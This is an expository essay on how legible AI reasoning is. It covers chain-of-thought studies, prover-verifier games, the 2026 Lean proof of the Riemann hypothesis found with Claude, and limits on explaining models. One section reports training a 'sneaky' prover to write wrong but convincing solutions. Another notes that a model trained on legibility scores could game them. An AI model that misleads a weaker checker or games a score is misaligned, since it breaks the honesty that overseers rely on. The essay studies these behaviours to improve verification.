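Emmons and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the scorer. They checked that its scores fell when they garbled the text or deleted steps, then had it score five models' correct answers to hard problems. With 4 points rescaled to 100%, average legibility ranged from 97% to 99.9% and average coverage from 95% to 99%. The five models date from 2025, and they expect the method to need updating as new kinds of text appear. They also advise developers not to train models on the scores, since a model could learn to get higher scores without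 becoming easier to read.

Human readers have been less impressed. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% for legibility on this test, but Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found that people had trouble with its text. They showed 100 people, in four groups of 25, answers to questions about the timing of events, along with one of four kinds of reasoning. Readers rated several statements on a five-point scale:

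| Kind of text | Could follow each step | Mentally demanding |
|---|---|---|
| R1's chain of thought | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of it by another model | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct steps generated by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The two studies used different questions, so their results may not conflict. A text can be exhausting to read even when every sentence is understandable, for the same reasons that some valid proofs are hard to follow. Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of text. Three of the models were most accurate when trained on R1's own text, while training on the program's steps, which people found clearest, led to poor accuracy.

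Ratings of how clear a text feels are a poor substitute for testing what readers can do with it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), 50 people evaluated reasoning in different formats. The formats they preferred were not the same as those that helped them check answers or those they trusted appropriately. Some preferred formats led readers to see errors in correct reasoning, or to trust the reasoning without wanting to verify it.

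### Can a weaker model use the reasoning?

Roytburg and colleagues tested usefulness directly, with small language models as the readers. They gave a small model the first part of a stronger model's chain of thought and had it finish the problem. If $\mu(x)$ is the small model's accuracy after it reads the first $x$ percent of the steps, and $X$ is the set of cut-off points, then the main score is

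$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x).$$

Suppose we show the small model the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the texts that two models wrote. With the first model's text, the small model gets 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of the problems right, for an average score of 67.5%. With the second model's text, it gets 10%, 20%, 30% and 95%, for an average score of about 39%. The complete texts are almost equally helpful, but the second model leaves most of the useful content until the end, perhaps by just stating the answer there.

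They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic puzzles in law school admission tests. The scores come only from problems that all the stronger models had solved, so a model can't score badly just because it got more answers wrong. These are eight of the 12 models:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|
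| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues' results show that accurate models don't always write text that weaker models can use, but there is little sign that accuracy prevents it. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and conclude that the most accurate models write text that is hard for weaker ones to use. This holds for the two most accurate models, but Kimi K2 is also among the most accurate and ranks first. Across the overall ranks of all 12 models, the correlation is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance.

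Longer texts tended to score higher, but adjusting for length left the ranking fairly similar (a correlation of 0.73 with the original). Counting only the parts before the correct answer first appears also left it fairly similar (0.84 on average), so the small models were not simply copying an answer already given in the text.

Transfer utility also helped predict whether a small model could check the reasoning. When another model planted errors in solutions to the mathematics problems, the small checker's warnings were more reliable for models with higher transfer utility (a correlation of 0.90). The correlation was nearly as strong for mistakes the models had made themselves. On the science questions it disappeared after adjusting for length, probably because the checker was too weak at science. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test whether people would find the same texts useful.

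### Readers can't tell which sentences matter

People who can follow the text may still be wrong about how the model used it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this with chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 easy arithmetic problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence with randomness switched off. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the model had depended on the removed sentence.

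They then recruited 80 people with university degrees and gave each the same 50 multiple-choice questions. In each question, a target sentence and four earlier sentences were marked, and removing only one of the four would change the target. As a hint, readers saw how the changed sentence would begin. The readers averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer over a question didn't help, and neither did a scientific background or experience with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half the readers chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

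In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have started to plan what to find first. A reader would naturally connect the target to an earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but removing that one didn't change the target, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem.

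This example makes the result less surprising, because readers look for the facts that support a statement, while the test measures what leads the model to write a particular sentence next. A remark with no mathematical content can change the order of the solution, and when a fact is stated twice, the model can still use it after either copy is removed. So readers may have understood the arithmetic and still been wrong about how the model produced the text. They did better with DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than with Qwen (21%), so the size of the gap depends on the model, and harder problems might also give different results.

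Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's effect on the final answer. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that the model, continuing from the text $s$, reaches the same final answer as in its original response. If the next step is $a$, its advantage is

$$A(s,a) = V(s \text{ followed by } a) - V(s).$$

They estimated $V$ by having the model continue 50 times from each point. Two steps in one geometry solution look equally important on the page but affected the probability differently. The first suggested a possible error in the problem's setup and had no effect. The later step suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and it raised the probability from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a wrong sign.

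Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate of a probability. Near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such estimates is about 10 points. Du and colleagues therefore looked for jumps that persisted over later steps. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure it had changed the probability by more than 10 points. In the main test, only 1.8% of steps qualified.

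They then tested whether language models could pick out these steps from the text alone. Without special training, even the best did poorly. Training them on measured examples helped much more when the original answer was wrong:

| Original answer | Consequential steps among the 0.5% rated most important | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

The ceiling is below 100% because noise in the measurements would keep even a perfect judge from a perfect score. The judges may have succeeded on wrong answers partly because the model often seemed to invent them at the very end, which is an easy clue. For right answers, the judges missed most of the steps where the solution had taken shape, the steps a scientist would most like to find. The judges were language models, and the solutions came from small ones, so we can't assume that people reading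 a stronger model's solutions would do equally badly.

A step can also be essential to an argument and have zero advantage. Suppose a solution needs 17 × 6, and the model always calculates it correctly. Writing "102" doesn't change the probability of the final answer, because the model was certain to write it, but the argument would be incomplete without it. Advantage shows where the outcome was decided, but readers also need the predictable steps to follow the reasoning.

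For the same reason, a probability that is high from the beginning doesn't necessarily mean that the model already has the answer. When Du and colleagues switched on the "thinking mode" of a small Qwen model, the share of responses in which the right answer was likely throughout rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved these problems before the response began. But every continuation included its own reasoning, so the model may instead have reliably worked out the answer each time.

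### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried to make solutions easier to check by rewarding more than the final answer. They used a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which estimates whether each solution is correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

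In each round, they train a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, then train the prover against it. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions to one problem scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, measured from their average. In the version that worked best, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Is the answer right? | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 2 | −2 |
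| 1 | No | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | No | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is correct, but the helpful prover gets no more reward for it than for a wrong one because the verifier scores it as unconvincing. The sneaky prover supplies wrong solutions that look right, so later verifiers have to learn to judge solutions by more than their style.

To see whether this helped people, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, the contractors became slower and less accurate as it went on. With the game, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these were as easy to check as the untrained model's solutions, and far more of them were correct. This is encouraging because the training had used only a small model as the verifier. But a verifier that was far too small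 made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

Training for legibility reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained this way solved 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

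Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. Training rewards a convincing translation if the solver was right and penalises it if the solver was wrong, so translation shouldn't make mistakes more persuasive. On grade-school mathematics, the solver got 57.0% of answers right and the translator 56.9%, while the prover in their version of the older game got only 22.3%. They caution that the prover may also have scored lower because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

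The translations were shorter and better organised than the original texts, but the paper did not test them on people. It calls a translation "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer. This shows only fidelity, since the translator could keep the answer but replace the solver's method with a completely different argument.

### What a chain of thought is still good for

Some researchers think the words a model writes hardly matter. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind the ratings of R1's text, compares them to mumbling to jog one's memory. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several findings that support this view. On benchmark mathematics questions, 30% to 60% of the steps in some leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on the answer. In another study, strings of dots worked as well as a readable chain of thought, so longer text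 can help a model even if the words mean nothing.

But the content of the reasoning can matter a great deal. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested questions for which more than 99% of responses included a particular item. Inserting a hint into the chain of thought reduced that to less than 15% for two Qwen models, though DeepSeek-R1's responses changed less. In Du and colleagues' geometry example, a single sentence also changes the likely outcome. Most steps may well have little effect while a few decide the answer.

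Emmons and colleagues argue that a model's chain of thought is most informative on hard problems, where the model can't do all the work internally and has to write some of it down. On an easy problem, the chain of thought may just justify an answer the model already had. This is a reason to be careful with the wrong-narratives experiment, which used problems the models could solve easily.

An incomplete text can help too. Roytburg and colleagues had small models continue from unfinished reasoning, and partial texts from some models were consistently more useful to them than those from others. A scientist could likewise take intermediate results and possible approaches from a chain of thought and fill in the missing steps herself.

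Readers may not get to see a model's original reasoning, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, the company released what Quanta Magazine describes as a "rewritten summary", which two human experts had produced with another OpenAI model. Such a summary can't show how the model found the proof, but mathematicians can still check whether the argument is valid.

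## Turning machine-checked proofs into explanations people can use

Once Lean has accepted a model's proof, mathematicians can be sure of the theorem before any of them has followed the argument, but they still lack an explanation. The most extreme example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for $s > 1$ is the sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. These zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

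On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions closely related to the zeta function. The release consisted of a four-page announcement and about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The first theorem of the written version began with the fact that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2.

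### Checking the proof in a day

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any large Lean proof that an AI produces. Does the formal statement mean what it should? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Could it be exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step? The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within about a day.

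The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Volunteers put it in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code. They also exported the finished proof as a file that can't run hidden instructions and checked it with several kernels written by different programmers.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that the exported proof is 61.6 GB and that an independent kernel called nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another kernel, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

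Mathematicians could not read Alpöge's proof, but they could rely on it without knowing what any module was for. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, observes that the proof was certified before a readable reconstruction existed. On the day of the release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford also posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians could read that proof, but they could not rely on it. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

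### Misleading names in the code

The names in the Lean files may mislead a reader looking for an explanation. A critic, Nielsen, noticed that the proof passes along a certificate with a part labelled "geometry". The code defines the geometric condition as `True`, so every object satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the whole proof was a tautology.

In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose a certificate has two parts, one stating "true" and the other stating 5 = 2 + 3. We can take the arithmetic from the second part even though the first adds nothing. Similarly, adding "2 = 2" to a valid proof can't make it invalid. Nielsen had conflated what an intermediate step means with whether the conclusion follows.

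Schiller then traced all 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items that the result depends on. The geometric part is created once, by filling it in with a trivial proof. Two later steps use it, but only to copy it into another certificate. He found no step that uses it to draw a conclusion, but he doesn't claim that it can be removed, and he didn't trace the other constructions that Nielsen had criticised.

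So the label doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it can mislead anyone trying to explain the proof. A reader or language model that relied on the names might write "the argument next verifies a geometric condition", which sounds informative but describes nothing the proof does.

### Maps of the proof

Readers began to map the proof within hours. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas, divides it into 14 components and condenses it into three sentences. Roughly, arithmetic gives an upper bound on a certain sum over primes. Analysis uses this bound to show that the zeta function has no zeros to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left of the line.

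The atlas gives a real plan of the proof and shows that nearly all the difficulty is in proving the limit. The last two stages are well understood, and Lean has checked them separately with the limit as an assumption. The atlas links its components to 107 declarations in the code, each a single definition or theorem. The complete proof depends on about 1.48 million declarations, so the atlas points to roughly one in 14,000.

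*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* takes the opposite approach and shows everything in a treemap, a picture in which each module is a rectangle and related modules sit together. Readers can zoom in, open the code, and colour the map by area of mathematics. But a program guessed those areas from the names each module uses, and its guesses matched a language model's reading only about half the time. The treemap also highlights where each stage of Alpöge's work seems to appear in the code, based on a blueprint by the GitHub user jae-63, who matched the stages to Lean names by searching and partial reading. It rates each match by the strength of the evidence.

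Size on such a map is a poor guide to importance. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds tools, many of them established theories that Mathlib didn't yet contain. A reader who starts with the largest rectangles could spend months on mathematics that number theorists have known for decades.

Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* maps the proof and measures how widely its steps are spread across fields. The proof would score 4 if its steps were spread evenly over four fields and 1 if they were all in one. Zador compares the proof to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching deeper than any person could. He warns that he isn't a mathematician and that a program generated the map. The map can show that an argument moves between many fields, but not how anyone found it. Torres describes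 a journalist's account of months of expert-guided work with Claude.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

About a hundred volunteers tried to make the proof easier to read by removing what it didn't need. By Jay's account, deleting everything the final theorems never used would have shortened the code by at most 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) cites another proposal, to remove 28,169 thin wrappers and merge 93,601 modules into 20,258. This would give a reader fewer files to open but leave most of the argument unchanged.

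On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, 99.56% fewer than the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that its theorem statements are identical to the originals and that six kernels accepted it.

The gap between 8% and 99.56% arises because pruning can delete a line only if nothing depends on it. In a long detour, every line supports the next, so a pruning program has to keep all of them. A rewrite can take a different route and drop the whole detour.

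Sernau's team also released a readable edition, four times as long as the compact one, with about 300,000 lines of code along with explanations and navigation guides. Only one file in the original had comments, so the added text alone must help a great deal. But the decision to publish both editions suggests that the people who knew the code best did not think the shortest version was the clearest.

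Researchers had already automated shortening for much smaller proofs. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (*ProofOptimizer*, 2025) trained a language model to rewrite Lean proofs repeatedly, with Lean rejecting any version that no longer proved the theorem. This shortened proofs by 87% on miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, by 57% on PutnamBench, which uses harder university problems, and by 49% on an AI system's proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Harder problems had smaller reductions, but the Riemann proof doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because so much of it was groundwork that nobody had tried to write concisely.

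Shortening a proof can also teach the reader something. Suppose a program proves the same kind of fact for three different numbers, using 40 lines each time. If it proves the general fact once and cites it three times, the 120 lines become 43, and the reader gets a statement worth remembering. Proof-Refactor, a tool that splits long proofs into reusable lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove a larger one), is meant to shorten proofs this way. Other ways of shortening can make a proof harder to follow. For example, Lean has commands that automatically search for a proof of a small step, and replacing ten explicit lines with one such command removes nine lines but hides the reasoning.

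### Translating upward

Even well-organised Lean proofs are hard to read for mathematicians who don't use Lean. One way to turn a proof into prose is to translate each step into a sentence, then summarise the sentences that together prove a lemma, then summarise the lemmas, and so on up to the theorem. Readers can start with the top-level summary and go down only where they want more detail, much as in Leron's structured proofs.

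For a proof this large, errors could add up. If each summary covered ten items from the level below, summarising 1.48 million declarations would take seven rounds. A statement with a 95% chance of staying undistorted in each round would have about a 70% chance of staying undistorted through all seven. The "geometry" label shows how an error could enter in the first round.

Lean can't catch such errors, because it checks the code, not the prose. The two can differ even when they appear together. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof that came with it. The Lean proof established the theorem, but it did not verify the written argument.

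Explorable Proofs lets readers do some of the checking themselves by opening a step of a written proof and testing it. In the earlier proof about primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, someone who doubts the claim about $M$ could try the list 3, 7, 11. Then $M = 4 \times 231 - 1 = 923$, which is 13 × 71. The factor 71 leaves a remainder of 3 and is not on the list, as claimed. One example can't prove the step, but it can expose a bad translation and show what the step is for. As with the e-proofs, though, interactive features don't automatically help.

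### The plan of the Riemann proof

The fullest written account so far is *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026), which appeared at the end of November. It follows Sernau's arrangement and is about 700 pages long, though the central idea takes about a page. It relies only on the existing mathematical literature, not on the Lean code. Language models helped draft and check it.

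We start with a weighted sum over the primes up to $x$, subtract its expected value, and call the remainder $R(x)$. If there were a zero with real part 0.6, then for a suitable choice of weights $R(x)$ would exceed $x^{-0.45}$ for arbitrarily large $x$. A zero with real part closer to 1/2 would allow only smaller rises. It is therefore enough to prove that, for every $\delta > 0$, $R(x)$ eventually stays below a constant times $x^{-1/2+\delta}$, and we don't need a lower bound.

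To prove this, Liu uses a space of automorphic forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry. The space has $D$ dimensions, and $n$ of the forms span nearly all of it. A determinant measures the volume of the box that these $n$ forms span, and the proof estimates this volume in two ways. The upper estimate contains the remainder. The lower one comes from arithmetic, through a general version of the fact that a nonzero whole number can't be smaller than 1. Together they give

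$$D(A - 3L) \le n(A - m\mathcal{R} + L) + 2DI.$$

Here $A$ is a large quantity common to both estimates, $L$ and $I$ are error terms, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a scaled-up version of $R(x)$ with some small corrections. Since $n$ is at most $D$ and $A + L$ is not negative, we can replace $n(A+L)$ on the right with $D(A+L)$. Then $A$ cancels, which leaves

$$n\,m\,\mathcal{R} \le D(4L + 2I).$$

Because $n$ is almost equal to $D$, $\mathcal{R}$ can't be much larger than $(4L+2I)/m$. Once we undo the scaling, the errors grow more slowly than any fixed power of $x$, while $m$ is about $\sqrt{x}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{x}$ gives the $x^{-1/2}$ we wanted.

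The 1/2 in the hypothesis therefore comes from $m$, the number of links in a chain of operations called theta lifts. Each lift carries automorphic forms from one symmetry group to another. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* traces the idea of building such a chain to Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. The method uses polynomials that vanish to high order, meaning many times over at the same point. These have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, and the chain of lifts takes their place. Alpöge was struck that the right length turned out to be $\sqrt{x}$, as Claude had suggested.

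This outline gives the top level of what Hamami and Morris would call the proof's plan, and some of the motivation Sanderson asks for. It doesn't explain why either estimate of the volume is true. In Liu's text, the step from the bound on the remainder to the zeros takes about seven pages. The parameters, the two estimates and everything they depend on take about 600 pages, and the appendices add more than 60.

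### Where the shorter accounts stop

Other accounts are much shorter, but they all leave out roughly the same part.

| Account | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The illustrated atlas, 20 November | 14 components | The limit on the sum over primes, for which it links to the Lean code |
| Rubinstein, 22 November | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses that together give the main inequality |
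| Liu, end of November | About 700 pages | Nothing beyond results in the literature |
| Holtz, 2 December | A short derivation | The key arithmetic bound |

Rubinstein wrote his guide with three AI systems, as an aid to studying the proof. It restates the hard part in terms of classical number theory and works through the simplest case in full, which should help readers who know that subject but not automorphic forms. The most recent account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), draws on the Lean proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. Holtz isolates what remains to be shown in a single estimate, and acknowledges that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound this estimate requires.

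These omissions are reasonable in a guide. But someone who reads only the short accounts will understand best how the bound implies the hypothesis, which was never the main obstacle, and will have to take the new mathematics on trust. The theorem isn't in doubt. Any mistake in Liu's 700 pages would be in the explanation, and mathematicians would try to fix it knowing that a correct proof exists.

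Liu's account is also shorter than people expected from the Lean code. Jay used the ratio of lines to pages in the original to estimate that the compact edition would correspond to nearly 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. Liu needed little more than half that, presumably because a written proof can cite theorems from the literature that have to be proved from scratch in Lean.

### Two results that people absorbed

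Other AI results have been easier to understand. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture using a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, reported in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

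The conjecture concerns polynomials that take a list of bits (0s and 1s) as input and always have a value between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies a good deal, the conjecture is that at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. The probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading its data $T$ times is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum computer on most inputs by reading the most influential bit, fixing its value in the polynomial, and repeating this with the polynomial that remains until the answer hardly varies. A quantum computer therefore couldn't answer with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one on most inputs.

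Experts already knew what the theorem was for and had a name for its central idea, "influence", which probably helped. The Riemann hypothesis is at least as familiar, but its proof relies on many fields, and Alpöge himself had little experience with some of the automorphic forms it uses.

The Jacobian conjecture presented a different problem, because its solution was easy to check but hard to explain. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one point into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomials can undo the map. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

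Verifying a counterexample of this kind only requires calculating the determinant to check that it is constant, and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao noted in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026) that this check is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the example.

The check therefore doesn't answer the most interesting question, which is why anyone would think to try these polynomials. If nobody would stumble on them by chance, there must be some structure behind them, and a digestion has to describe that structure so that trying them seems reasonable, as with the choice of $M$ in the proof about primes. Shortening the verification wouldn't help, because it is already about as short as it could be.

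### What an unread proof is worth

Tao uses the same metaphor for larger results. Torres reports that on the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were, from a readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written only in Lean.

Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about how much it matters to turn a machine-checked proof into something people can understand. Cohn argues that an opaque solution leaves other people with the work of understanding it. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further and hold that a proof must be intelligible and shareable. By that standard, Alpöge's November release guaranteed that the theorem is true, but it becomes a proof in the full sense only as people learn to follow it.

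Letovsky replies that an unreadable proof may have a clearer equivalent, and that we can search for it. Events in the weeks after the announcement support him. Automatic pruning had barely reduced the code, yet a rewrite was ready in five days, and Liu's complete written account took only a few more. Language models did much of this work, so people may not have to make such proofs understandable by hand.

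But searching for a better version requires a way to recognise one. Lean can confirm that two versions prove the same theorem, and counting lines is trivial, but no program can yet determine whether a mathematician would find one of them clearer. Kirchner and colleagues' training game suggests one substitute, testing whether a weaker model can follow the argument. None of the people who produced these accounts has reported testing what readers learned from them. According to Torres, Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

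People also need a reason to do this work. Sanderson argues that solving problems has always been a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want, and that the proxy fails once machines can produce proofs that nobody understands. He would give a good motivated explanation the kind of academic credit that a new proof used to earn. Such explanations do have an audience. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December, eleven days after the announcement, to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof.

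## What a short account leaves out, and how to check it

The shorter guides to the Riemann proof leave out its hardest part, but readers can find it in Liu's 700 pages. For a trained model, however, the only complete description is the list of its parameters, so anyone who writes a readable account has to decide how much of the model's behaviour to leave out.

### Trading length against error

We can write this decision as a formula. For a model $f$, choose the explanation $g$ that minimises

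$$\text{length}(g) + \lambda \cdot \text{error}(f, g).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the extra length we would accept to remove one unit of error. For the four formulas in the earlier example of a force that weakens with distance, a weight of 1 gives totals of 163, 25, 5.03 and 11.02, so the third formula is best. It has the lowest total for any weight between about 0.09 and 1,200, so even people who weigh length against error very differently would agree on it. Explanations of neural networks rarely include such a clear best choice, and when there isn't one, the right weight depends on what the explanation is for.

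Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, studies the same trade-off by finding either the smallest error that an explanation of at most $k$ bits can achieve or the shortest explanation with an error of at most $\delta$. Rao measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a function. No program can calculate this number in general, so it is useful for proving limits but not for scoring a particular explanation.

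One limit is that any explanation much shorter than the shortest program for the model must differ from the model's output on at least one input. This is true almost by definition, since an explanation that matched the model on every input would be a shorter program for it. The limit is also weak, because one wrong output in a billion satisfies it. And the shortest program may be far shorter than the network, which could use 750,000 parameters to compute something that fits on one line.

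### Most functions have no short description

A counting argument gives a stronger limit. A string of $k$ bits can distinguish at most $2^k$ functions. With $n$ yes-or-no inputs there are $2^n$ possible cases, and a function can answer yes or no in each, so there are $2^{2^n}$ functions. Giving each one its own description takes about $2^n$ bits per function, as many as a table of all its answers. For ten inputs the table has 1,024 bits, and fewer than one function in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter.

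Tolerating errors helps, but not enough. Rao's proof shows that for nearly all functions, an explanation up to about 18% of the table's length must be wrong in at least a quarter of cases, compared with half for guessing. With 20 inputs, the table has about a million bits, so 18% is about 189,000 bits. Rao claims the same error rate for explanations almost as long as the table, but storing 90% of the answers and guessing the rest would be wrong only about 5% of the time.

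These results describe functions picked at random rather than trained models. In a random function, we can't use the answers we have seen to predict the others. The jet classifier did well on 5 million jets it wasn't trained on, so it must have learned something with structure. Some functions with enormous tables have very short descriptions, such as the earlier rule that checks whether the number of negative inputs is even.

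Good predictions on new data show only that some compression is possible. A function whose full table is too large to store could be compressed to a million bits and still be unreadable. Smoothness doesn't guarantee a short account either. Rao describes a smooth function by dividing the space of inputs into boxes and giving one value for each box. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and we want errors no larger than 0.05. With three inputs this takes 5,832 boxes, but with ten it takes about $10^{15}$. A short account needs something more, such as data that varies in only a few directions or a formula for the function.

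Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, derive a limit that takes the difficulty of the task into account. Leaving out small terms, it is

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \text{length}(e) \ge C(y \mid x).$$

Let $e$ be a completely faithful explanation of how a model responds to the input $x$, and let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives the right answer $y$. We can calculate the model's probabilities from $e$, and another $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits are enough to pick out $y$. Together, $e$ and those bits make a program that produces $y$ from $x$, so their total length can't be less than $C(y \mid x)$, the length of the shortest such program. If $C(y \mid x)$ is 1,000 bits and the model gives the right answer a probability of $2^{-200}$, the explanation needs at least roughly 800 bits.

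Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, a readable explanation and complete faithfulness. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use. That is sensible advice, but their inequality is often weak. A program can always just print the answer, so $C(y \mid x)$ is never much larger than the answer's length. The inequality therefore hardly restricts the explanation of a classifier that only outputs "W jet" or "ordinary jet". It restricts explanations more when the output is an image or a long text. Suzuki and Wang also grant that the problem would disappear if a short program captured the true relation between inputs and outputs. They doubt that such a program exists for language, but they call this a hypothesis.

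### Is the valuable part the unexplainable part?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes much further. The argument compares language models with expert systems, programs from the 1980s that encoded specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. It has four steps:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
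3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models, which contradicts the first step.

Cheng concludes that whatever makes language models better than expert systems is exactly what no readable rules can capture.

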